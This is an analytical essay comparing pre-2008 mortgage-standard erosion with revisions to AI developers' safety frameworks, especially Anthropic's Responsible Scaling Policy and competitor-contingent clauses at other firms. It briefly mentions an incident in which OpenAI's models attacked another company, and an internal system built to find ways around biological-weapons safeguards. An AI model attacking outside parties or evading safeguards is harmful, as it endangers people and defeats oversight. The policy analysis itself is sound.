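Suppose a lender can spend $500 checking a borrower's income, and the check lowers the chance of default by two percentage points. If a default costs the loan's owner $80,000, the check saves $1,600 on average, so a lender that keeps its loans will do the check. A lender that sells its loans will check only if buyers pay more for well-checked loans or can return bad ones. If buy-back clauses return a quarter of the losses to the lender, the check saves it only $400, less than the check costs. A lender that expects to be bankrupt by the time the claims arrive can ignore even that $400 saving.

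The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, described "yield spread premiums" that lenders paid brokers for steering borrowers into more expensive loans. Borrowers often never learned about these payments, according to the conclusions quoted by Calculated Risk (2011). *Home Insecurity*, a report by the think tank Demos, describes how lenders and brokers blacklisted appraisers who refused to inflate their estimates of what a house was worth. Honest appraisers therefore lost work to compliant ones, much as strict garages in New York lost drivers.

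Investors relied on the rating agencies because these bonds had no guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy and securitise ordinary mortgages. A trader told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that buyers of the new bonds had to worry about getting their money back. The securitiser chose and paid the agency, and Becker and Milbourn's work on Fitch suggests that this arrangement is vulnerable to competition. Charles Prince, Citigroup's former chief executive, told the commission that securitisation resembled a factory line, and that as more mortgages went into it, their quality fell.

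The firms in the middle of the chain also suffered losses. Lehman Brothers, which had packaged large numbers of mortgages, still owned so much property debt in 2008 that it went bankrupt. A firm that knew the loans were bad would have had good reason to sell them all.

### Where new lenders arrived

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues used more than 50 million mortgage applications from 2000 to 2006 to test whether competition had loosened lending standards. They compared rejection rates in 379 metropolitan areas, controlling for local incomes, unemployment, house prices and permanent differences between areas. They identified subprime lenders from an official list.

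When newcomers' share of subprime applications was 10 percentage points higher, established subprime lenders' rejection rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower. This is a modest effect, since they rejected 51% of applicants on average. Among prime lenders, who serve people with good credit, the difference was only about 0.2 points. Newcomers' funding costs were 2.7% of their liabilities, compared with 2.9% for established lenders. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues think this advantage forced established lenders to relax their standards to keep customers.

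Past rejection rates were almost uncorrelated with later entry by new lenders, which makes it less likely that lax standards attracted the newcomers rather than resulted from their arrival. The number of lenders in an area is a less reliable measure of competition. In most of the estimates, subprime lenders rejected fewer applicants where they had more rivals, but this relationship changed sign and lost its statistical significance in a check that used migration into an area to isolate the effect of demand for loans.

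Growing demand had a clearer effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in applications went with a 4-point fall in subprime rejections. One explanation is that lenders normally have reason to distrust unknown applicants, because another lender may already have turned them down. In a boom, more of the unknown applicants are new to the market, so screening each one becomes less worthwhile. Every lender can then rationally check less, even though the system as a whole becomes more fragile. The published version (Dell’Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) emphasises demand, and its summary does not mention competition from new lenders.

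This evidence suggests that competition played a real but limited role. It cannot show whether lenders thought they were doing anything wrong, since a lender may lawfully decide to accept riskier customers.

### The dispute over a credit score of 620

Keys and colleagues examined whether lenders became careless because they could sell their loans. They studied more than a million securitised home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Their test relied on a rule of thumb by which investors were thought to prefer loans with credit scores of 620 or above, even though a borrower with a score of 621 is almost identical to one with 619. If selling loans weakens screening, loans just above the 620 threshold should perform worse than their scores predict.

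There were more than twice as many low-documentation loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to those just below. About 5% of low-documentation loans defaulted within two years, and the default rate was 10–25% higher just above 620 than just below, even though borrowers above it had slightly better scores. Loans with full documentation showed no such difference at their own cutoff of 600. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had put less effort into judging things a buyer of the loan could not see, such as whether the borrower's income was stable.

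Bubb and Kaufman explain the same jump differently in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to use credit-score cutoffs to decide how carefully to examine an applicant, and lenders' software spread the practice. A borrower at 621 would get a lighter check whether or not the lender planned to sell the loan.

Keys and colleagues' main data contained only securitised loans, so they could not test whether lenders were more likely to sell loans with credit scores just above 620 than just below it. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans the lenders kept. They found that defaults jumped at both 620 and 660, but the proportion of loans sold did not. The cutoffs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had shut down.

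Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets, one for loans sold to Fannie and Freddie and one for loans sold to private securitisers. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found that defaults jumped but sales did not among loans too large for Fannie and Freddie to buy.

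The two sides also disagree about the effects of laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues found that the difference at 620 shrank while the laws were in force, and attributed this to loans being harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman pointed out that the laws restricted risky lending directly, and found that the laws did not change the proportion of loans sold.

Bubb and Kaufman's argument is more convincing, so the jump at 620 is weak evidence that securitisation made lenders careless. Securitisation could still have made them careless in other ways. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues found that lenders rejected fewer subprime applications in places where they sold more of their loans, especially from 2004, though that is only a correlation. Selling mortgages was not new, either. Bubb and Kaufman report that the industry securitised 65% of new mortgage lending in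 1993 and 68% in 2006.

If Keys and colleagues are right, lenders knowingly skimped on checks where buyers would not notice, although this need not have broken any contract. Bubb and Kaufman's explanation implies instead that lenders were following the buyers' own instructions when they checked less carefully. In that case, powerful buyers could enforce a norm through contracts and software without a regulator, as long as they wanted to keep it.

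### False descriptions of loans

Lying about a loan, for example by hiding a second mortgage, is easier to classify. If a house is worth $200,000 and has a $160,000 mortgage, the owner appears to have $40,000 at stake, and the lender could recover its money even if the price fell by a fifth. But if the owner has secretly borrowed the other $40,000 through a second mortgage, any fall in the price leaves the house worth less than the debts on it.

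*Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, 2015) found that for 7–14% of the loans studied, sellers had given investors false information about the owner's stake in the home. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar ones. Every reputable firm in the sample had sold some of them. The false information was probably introduced after the borrower had dealt with the lender.

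Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, found a much higher figure because they also looked for inflated appraisals and for investors who falsely claimed they would live in the house. About 48% of loans had at least one sign of misreporting. In two-thirds of the cases with an unreported second mortgage, the same lender had issued both loans. An innocent mistake is hard to believe in those cases because the lender already had the correct information in its own records.

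It is less clear that the lies caused the crisis. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) argues that deception had little or no effect on what investors bought. Piskorski and colleagues found that pools containing misreported loans did not sell at a discount. This could mean either that investors were fooled or that they did not care, but sellers who lied broke a norm in both cases.

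### Mistaken beliefs about house prices

The economists Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen think that borrowers, lenders and investors mostly shared a mistaken belief that house prices would keep rising. They doubt that well-informed insiders deceived naive outsiders. If prices rise, a borrower who cannot afford the payments can sell the house or refinance, and nobody loses much. The economists point to analysts at Lehman Brothers who in 2005 estimated quite accurately how badly subprime loans would perform if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, but gave that scenario a 5% chance.

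This account explains why firms such as Lehman kept so much mortgage debt, which is hard to understand if they knew it was toxic. The FDIC's history of the crisis emphasises low interest rates and worldwide demand for safe-looking investments with good returns, both of which would have encouraged the same optimism. On this view, many lenders relaxed their standards because they thought the old ones had become too strict.

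Optimism may explain why so many employees tolerated lenders concealing second mortgages that the lenders had issued themselves, since a false statement seems harmless if the loan is expected to be repaid. But it cannot explain why a lender would conceal such a mortgage in the first place. Mistaken beliefs and deliberate breaches could therefore have reinforced each other. Competition may also have contributed to these beliefs, because a cautious lender lost business every year that prices kept rising.

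### Choosing a regulator

American banks could choose among regulators by choosing a charter, the licence under which they operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised national banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised federal savings institutions, known as thrifts. State-chartered banks answered to both their state and a federal agency. The OCC and OTS relied on fees from the firms they regulated. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, says this made them reluctant to act against a bank that might switch regulators and take its fees with it.

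Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, changed regulators in March 2007, when the Office of Thrift Supervision approved its move from a national bank charter to a thrift charter. The company had said it wanted a single main regulator. Its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, added that the move "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives", according to *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd* in National Mortgage News. Countrywide had made most of its boom-time loans by then, so the switch cannot have caused them.

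Risky banks may seek out lenient regulators, which makes it hard to measure whether lenient regulators make banks riskier. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using a law under which state and federal examiners took turns inspecting the same state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The examiners applied identical rules and rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5. The schedule did not depend on a bank's condition, so neither group should have systematically inspected the banks when they were in worse health.

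Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. Under federal supervision, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital to absorb losses. More banks failed in states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and when they had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no sign that examiners were doing favours for future employers. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reported that state regulators disputed the study and complained that two of its authors worked for the Federal Reserve, itself a federal bank regulator. That affiliation is a fair reason for caution, but the rotation makes it hard to attribute the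 difference to which banks each side inspected.

The banks in the study were mostly small and healthy, so the study is only indirect evidence about the largest subprime lenders. Agarwal and colleagues mention one of these lenders, Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. Congressional investigators blamed the collapse largely on the failure of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and a second federal agency to act together in time.

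Other evidence suggests that the choice of regulator mattered less than critics think. *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (Zaring, The Regulatory Review, 2012) reports that shares in thrifts did only slightly worse than shares in banks during 2008, if at all. It also reports no significant difference in performance between institutions that had switched charters and the rest, though the samples were small. But share prices in a panic are a crude measure of supervision, and thrifts and banks would also have done about equally badly if regulators competing for banks had all become more lenient.

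Many subprime lenders were not banks and had no federal safety regulator to choose. Only the Federal Reserve could have set lending rules for the whole market. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the Fed had made little use of this power. The Fed fined Citigroup over lending violations, but made only minimal changes to rules that covered a narrow set of high-cost mortgages.

### Warnings that went unheeded

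After the crash, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that people in finance and government had ignored or discounted signs of trouble, including widespread reports of predatory lending. A housing bubble was much easier to recognise by then, but some earlier warnings had described what lenders were already doing, without predicting house prices. In 2000, for example, a report by the Treasury and the federal housing department (HUD) listed loans to people who could not repay them and misconduct by brokers and appraisers.

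Securitisers also checked samples of the loans they were buying but disregarded the results, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Regulators increasingly expected trouble in the housing market but thought it would not spread. By one measure, the percentage of borrowers who defaulted within months of taking out a loan almost doubled between the summer of 2006 and late 2007, which suggests that many could never have afforded the payments.

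The Commission's six Democrats endorsed its report. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* describes the dissent of its four Republicans, so the report's conclusion that better oversight could have prevented the crisis was not a consensus. The accounts of ignored checks are more useful here than that conclusion, because a firm that commissions a test and disregards a bad result cannot say it had no reason to worry.

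### What restored standards

Losses stopped the worst lending before any new rule or large penalty did, and without a regulator having to prove that anyone had broken a rule. As defaults rose in 2007, investors stopped buying subprime bonds. Lenders that depended on selling their loans soon ran out of money, and by 2008 the private market for mortgage bonds had closed.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which turned the old norm into a legal duty. The ability-to-repay rule, in force since January 2014, requires lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement, based on verified information, that the borrower can repay. Borrowers can sue over a violation. They can also use it as a defence against foreclosure, even by an investor who bought the loan, so investors have a reason to care how the original lender behaved.

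The Act also requires securitisers or lenders to keep a 5% stake in the mortgages they securitise, as Bubb and Kaufman note, but regulators exempted "qualified mortgages", the loans that meet the main safety standard. Qualified mortgages also give the lender legal protection under the ability-to-repay rule. At first, a loan usually qualified only if the borrower's debt payments were no more than 43% of income or if Fannie or Freddie could buy the loan. Since October 2022, the main test has instead compared the loan's price with a market benchmark. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which wrote the rule, can revise that test, but only Congress can repeal the statutory duty to check that borrowers can repay.

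The economists Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon isolated part of the rule's effect by comparing large loans on either side of the 43% limit. They estimated that the rule eliminated about 15% of the affected lending and reduced the debts of 20% of the remaining borrowers. So the legal threat changed lenders' behaviour even after the panic had passed. But they calculated that these changes would have only slightly reduced defaults during the crisis.

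Wagner (2016), a lawyer for low-income homeowners in West Virginia, told Congress that Dodd-Frank's stricter standards for appraisals had dramatically reduced fraud. But many of the subprime lenders behind the earlier frauds had already gone out of business, so the new standards may explain only part of the drop. House prices rose steeply again from 2020 to 2022 without a return of subprime lending on its former scale. This is some evidence that the rules worked, but lenders also remembered the crash, and Fannie and Freddie, by then under government control, dominated the market.

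The large settlements came too late to explain the recovery. JPMorgan agreed to pay $13 billion in 2013, and Bank of America $16.65 billion in 2014. JPMorgan acknowledged that employees had sometimes let loans into the bonds knowing that the loans did not meet the standards it had described to investors. Much of the conduct had taken place at firms that the two banks bought during the crisis, including Washington Mutual and Countrywide, so the shareholders who paid were often not the ones who had profited.

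Few senior people faced prosecution. Mozilo settled a civil case for $67.5 million in 2010 and faced no criminal charges. Kareem Serageldin, a Credit Suisse executive, received 30 months in prison, but for hiding losses on mortgage bonds, not for making or selling bad loans. The mistaken-beliefs account helps explain why there were so few cases, because prosecutors must prove intent to convict someone of fraud, and an executive who shared the general optimism has a plausible defence. A rule requiring a specific check avoids this problem, because a regulator only has to show that the lender skipped it.

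### Similarities and differences with AI

Lending standards fell through many small decisions, each reasonable-looking compared with what competitors were already doing. The same could happen to AI safety testing if each developer shortens its tests a little and then treats the shorter version as normal. If a developer thinks the old tests were excessive, as many lenders thought income checks were, outsiders need to ask whether it had evidence and what it did with test results that contradicted its view.

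In both industries, people who had no say in lowering standards bear much of the harm. But a mortgage lender could sell a loan and most of its risk within months, whereas an AI developer usually keeps running its own model under its own name. The developer therefore has more reason to worry about its reputation and lawsuits than a lender that planned to sell the loan. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is an exception because it can't monitor or withdraw the copies.

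An AI developer that sells in Europe cannot escape European law by changing its charter, but it can release a model first where the rules are weaker. Governments that want AI investment may hesitate to be strict, much as state examiners went easier on banks when local jobs were at risk. Agarwal and colleagues' results also suggest that two governments could adopt the same AI rule and enforce it very differently.

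Bad mortgage loans began to default within months, investors lost money, and the funding stopped. AI development may lack this correction, because a skipped safety test may cost a developer's investors nothing until a disaster happens, and withdrawing their money then would be too late to prevent it.

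## Changes to AI companies' written safety commitments

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed Anthropic. Many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's text, so a change in its wording can affect the whole industry.

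### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Higher levels required stronger protection against misuse and theft. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the requirements for their level.

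In a footnote about rivals, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom. According to Williams and Freund, the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

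Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated the promise as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. But this second version also widened the exception, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

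This was a competitor-contingent clause, which makes a company's obligation depend on what its rivals do. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think many readers took the promise to be firmer than it was. They add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

Anthropic made other changes for reasons that had nothing to do with rivals. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records three of them:

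- In October 2024, the company lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter one had led staff to test often instead of thoroughly.
- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It had found that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.
- In May 2025, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that someone seeking a biological weapon was more likely to trick a model into helping than to steal it.

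These claims to have learned something new are plausible. However, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the two changes that spring reduced its workload just as the requirements took effect. Convenience would explain the changes about as well. Neither explanation requires competition, though a company in less of a hurry would have had less need to save time.

### The February 2026 rewrite

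Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to hold back a dangerous model. It separated the measures Anthropic planned to take whatever its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) would have required any model that could dramatically speed up AI research to be protected by security that could at least stop thieves working for a state. The new version instead recommended that level of security to the industry. For its own model of this kind, Anthropic planned to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, examine the model's behaviour systematically and improve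 its tests for misuse.

The new text therefore permits conduct that the old one ruled out, so the change is erosion if the danger remains. But as Williams and Freund point out, the company weakened only its promises about future models. It did not lower any existing protection.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that tests had turned out to be less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the answer was still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

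Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached its thresholds, but federal officials were prioritising competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of safety alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet build security good enough to stop the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

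Inconclusive tests help explain why Anthropic replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for strong arguments, but not why it made its duty to delay depend on rivals. Doubt about a model's danger is usually a reason for more caution, and Anthropic had itself responded to such doubt by adding safeguards. Its old promise required it to stop if a safeguard was impossible. Anthropic dropped that requirement because it expected others to carry on, so competition best explains the change to the duty to delay. Politics contributed by making it less likely that a law would bind all developers at once.

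Williams and Freund identify another motive. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. This problem would exist without rivals, but a race makes it worse because a company that pauses can fall behind.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and still listed version 3.4, effective 8 July, as current on 2 December. Some revisions tightened the policy and others loosened it. In April, the company added that it might pause even where no specific clause required it. It also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to demand outside reviews.

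In May, Anthropic redefined its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. The February version covered models that significantly helped expert teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version covers models that can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold harder to reach. But it also includes weapons whose consequences would only be comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. The change is therefore difficult to classify as a weakening or a strengthening. Anthropic said the new definition better matched the threat it was worried about.

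In July, the company limited access to completely unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had been entitled to see them. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. It also committed to disclosing when it had removed something from a public report.

The main wording on dangerous models has changed as follows:

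| Version | Promise about a dangerous model | Effect of rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause or delay whenever safety measures fall behind | None, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Do not train or deploy it unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | A careless rival may justify weaker safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay only in specified situations | Decides whether there is any duty to delay |
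| July 2026 | As in February, but "strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in February |

### Three scenarios involving competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
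|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
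| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not require delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation in which the models of AI races predict the least caution. The second scenario applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model is careful, so one careless competitor is enough to rule it out.

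Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is clear or strong enough. It admits that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. When the evidence is weak, the duty to delay does not apply, so uncertainty about rivals tends to favour continuing development.

The threshold for automating AI research has become especially important. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed. The doubling must be relative to both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it had seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

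Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold each year, they would have to improve 81-fold. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count cases where AI tools only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress.

Four months later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The July clarification had made the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic did not use it to avoid declaring the threshold met.

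The declaration probably did not require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had equal scores in late November, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. It would also have been hard to show that every competitor had contained catastrophic risk. Under version 2.2, by contrast, dramatic acceleration would have required security against state-level theft, unless Anthropic had used its exception for careless competitors.

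### Would pausing alone help?

Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that a careful developer's pause could make the world less safe. It said that if such a developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

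Critics can reply that the original promise was meant for this situation. A promise to stop matters only when a company has strong reasons to continue, and the 2023 footnote had rejected the excuse that others were doing the same. The company would have had little need to mention a race to the bottom if it had expected its competitors to pause too. The change therefore reverses the company's principle on this point, although that reversal began with the wider exception of October 2024.

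The reversal could still be right. Anthropic's argument depends partly on how rivals would respond to a pause. In Gan's scenario, the other labs slowed down when one did, which would make a pause worthwhile even if nobody had agreed to join it. But a rival with little to lose from a disaster may get ahead, as Anthropic fears.

The argument also depends on Anthropic's safety research and influence being valuable enough to outweigh the danger its own models add. Outsiders can do little to check this, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in believing it. OpenAI could make the same argument about Anthropic, and if both companies accept it, neither will pause.

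Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been credible evidence that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted governments to deal with the collective action problem. They think a report that calls the risk unacceptably high while defending a release would get much less attention. But they were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the promise, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would keep it.

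Lifland (2026) takes the idea of a signal further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, research would resume, as slowly as possible without losing the race. The plan is consistent with Anthropic's premise that rivals matter, but the pause would be an opening offer instead of a permanent sacrifice. The plan would fail if China never intended to agree and used the time to catch up.

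Anthropic's statements to investors support the view that competition limits its restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that most measures to slow AI must apply to the whole industry, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. Yet Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company paused the general release of new frontier models a month after that filing. Its written duties therefore do not fully show how much delay it will accept. Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he states this only as an intention and gives no test for when it would apply.

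### More disclosure, with limits

In place of the promise it dropped, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most dangerous ones it uses internally. Each report must estimate the overall risk and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If an important part of the justification is that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

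This matters because an unreleased model can still cause harm, for example if someone steals it. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their view of the rewrite went from rather negative to more positive, mainly because of the reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a new public list of safety goals. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep.

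The goals are not binding, and Anthropic judges its own progress. For example, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed a goal set for January 2027. The goal was to build an internal system that found ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. This target is specific and useful, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

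An independent review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company cannot stop them from publishing criticism, but they must not disclose its confidential information.

One review has already shown why outside access is valuable. METR, a non-profit evaluator, saw the private version of Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its research threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just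 short of the required 2, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review, and it kept some of its forecasts secret, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Competition can therefore weaken norms of disclosure as well as restraint. Anthropic's explanation may also reflect a sincere concern for safety, since helping careless rivals would increase the danger. But the November declaration relied on forecasts, so readers could not check the evidence for it.

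Williams and Freund also think Anthropic could have promised more without help from its rivals. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff or level of spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every model above a set level of capability. These measures would have cost relatively little, so competition does not explain their absence well. Competition also does not excuse what they see as too little effort by Anthropic to promote regulation, which Anthropic's own argument implies is the real solution.

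### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers had made their commitments depend on what rivals did before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it could reduce its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

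Suppose OpenAI normally requires safeguards that stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50%. OpenAI might reason that criminals will use the rival's model anyway, and lower its own requirement to 60%. It would still be more careful than the rival, but much less careful than before. If other companies followed the same rule, the least careful developer would determine how far the others could lower their requirements.

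The clause's conditions limit this danger. The public announcement would let outsiders challenge the decision, and the requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents companies from undercutting one another indefinitely. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to a change in risk, which would mean that new knowledge was the reason for any reduction in safeguards. However, a competitor's release triggers the clause, so competition would be the underlying cause.

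Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework contained a more general condition. The company recommended some safeguards to the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. It said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. DeepMind's condition gave outsiders less to check than OpenAI's specific ones.

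In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. A model does not meet that description if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, so a rival's release could relax Meta's commitment without Meta rewriting the framework or announcing an exception.

Such comparisons can be reasonable, since withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But a second model can still add risk, for example if attackers can get past its safeguards but not the first model's. If two companies are about to release similar models, each can also cite the other's plans to justify its own release. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out that reasoning by excluding other companies' language models from the comparison.

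The dates also suggest that Anthropic's rewrite didn't start the trend, though the company's wider exception of October 2024 came before all three of these clauses. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding similar reports and reviews.

### The dispute over military use

In a dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, the Defense Department, one of its customers, asked the company to weaken its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those limits were not part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers only catastrophic risks. The department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term the government normally reserves for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

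The pressure on Anthropic was more political than competitive, because the demand came from a government that could punish the company as well as take its business elsewhere. But competition made the pressure more effective, because OpenAI was ready with its own deal. A department that depended on a single supplier would have found it harder to drop that supplier.

It is less clear that the norm itself eroded. Anthropic kept its restrictions, although doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. The second condition could be weaker than a ban on autonomous weapons, since an officer can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets. If OpenAI did accept looser terms, the government replaced a strict supplier with a more flexible one, and the norm weakened across the industry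 even though Anthropic's restrictions stayed the same.

The surge in downloads of Claude created competitive pressure in the opposite direction. Unlike a skipped safety test, the refusal was public and easy to understand, so customers who cared about it could reward the company.

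## Whether AI companies keep their safety commitments

Outsiders often cannot tell whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out. The evidence comes mainly from scorecards based on public documents, disputes over particular releases, and an accident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models attacked another company.

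### Scores for the White House promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 had done.

The research team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from their wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions: whether the company described its security practices for the weights, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and limited which staff could reach the weights. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest. A company scored a point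 only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten ranged from 53% (IBM) to 13% (Apple).

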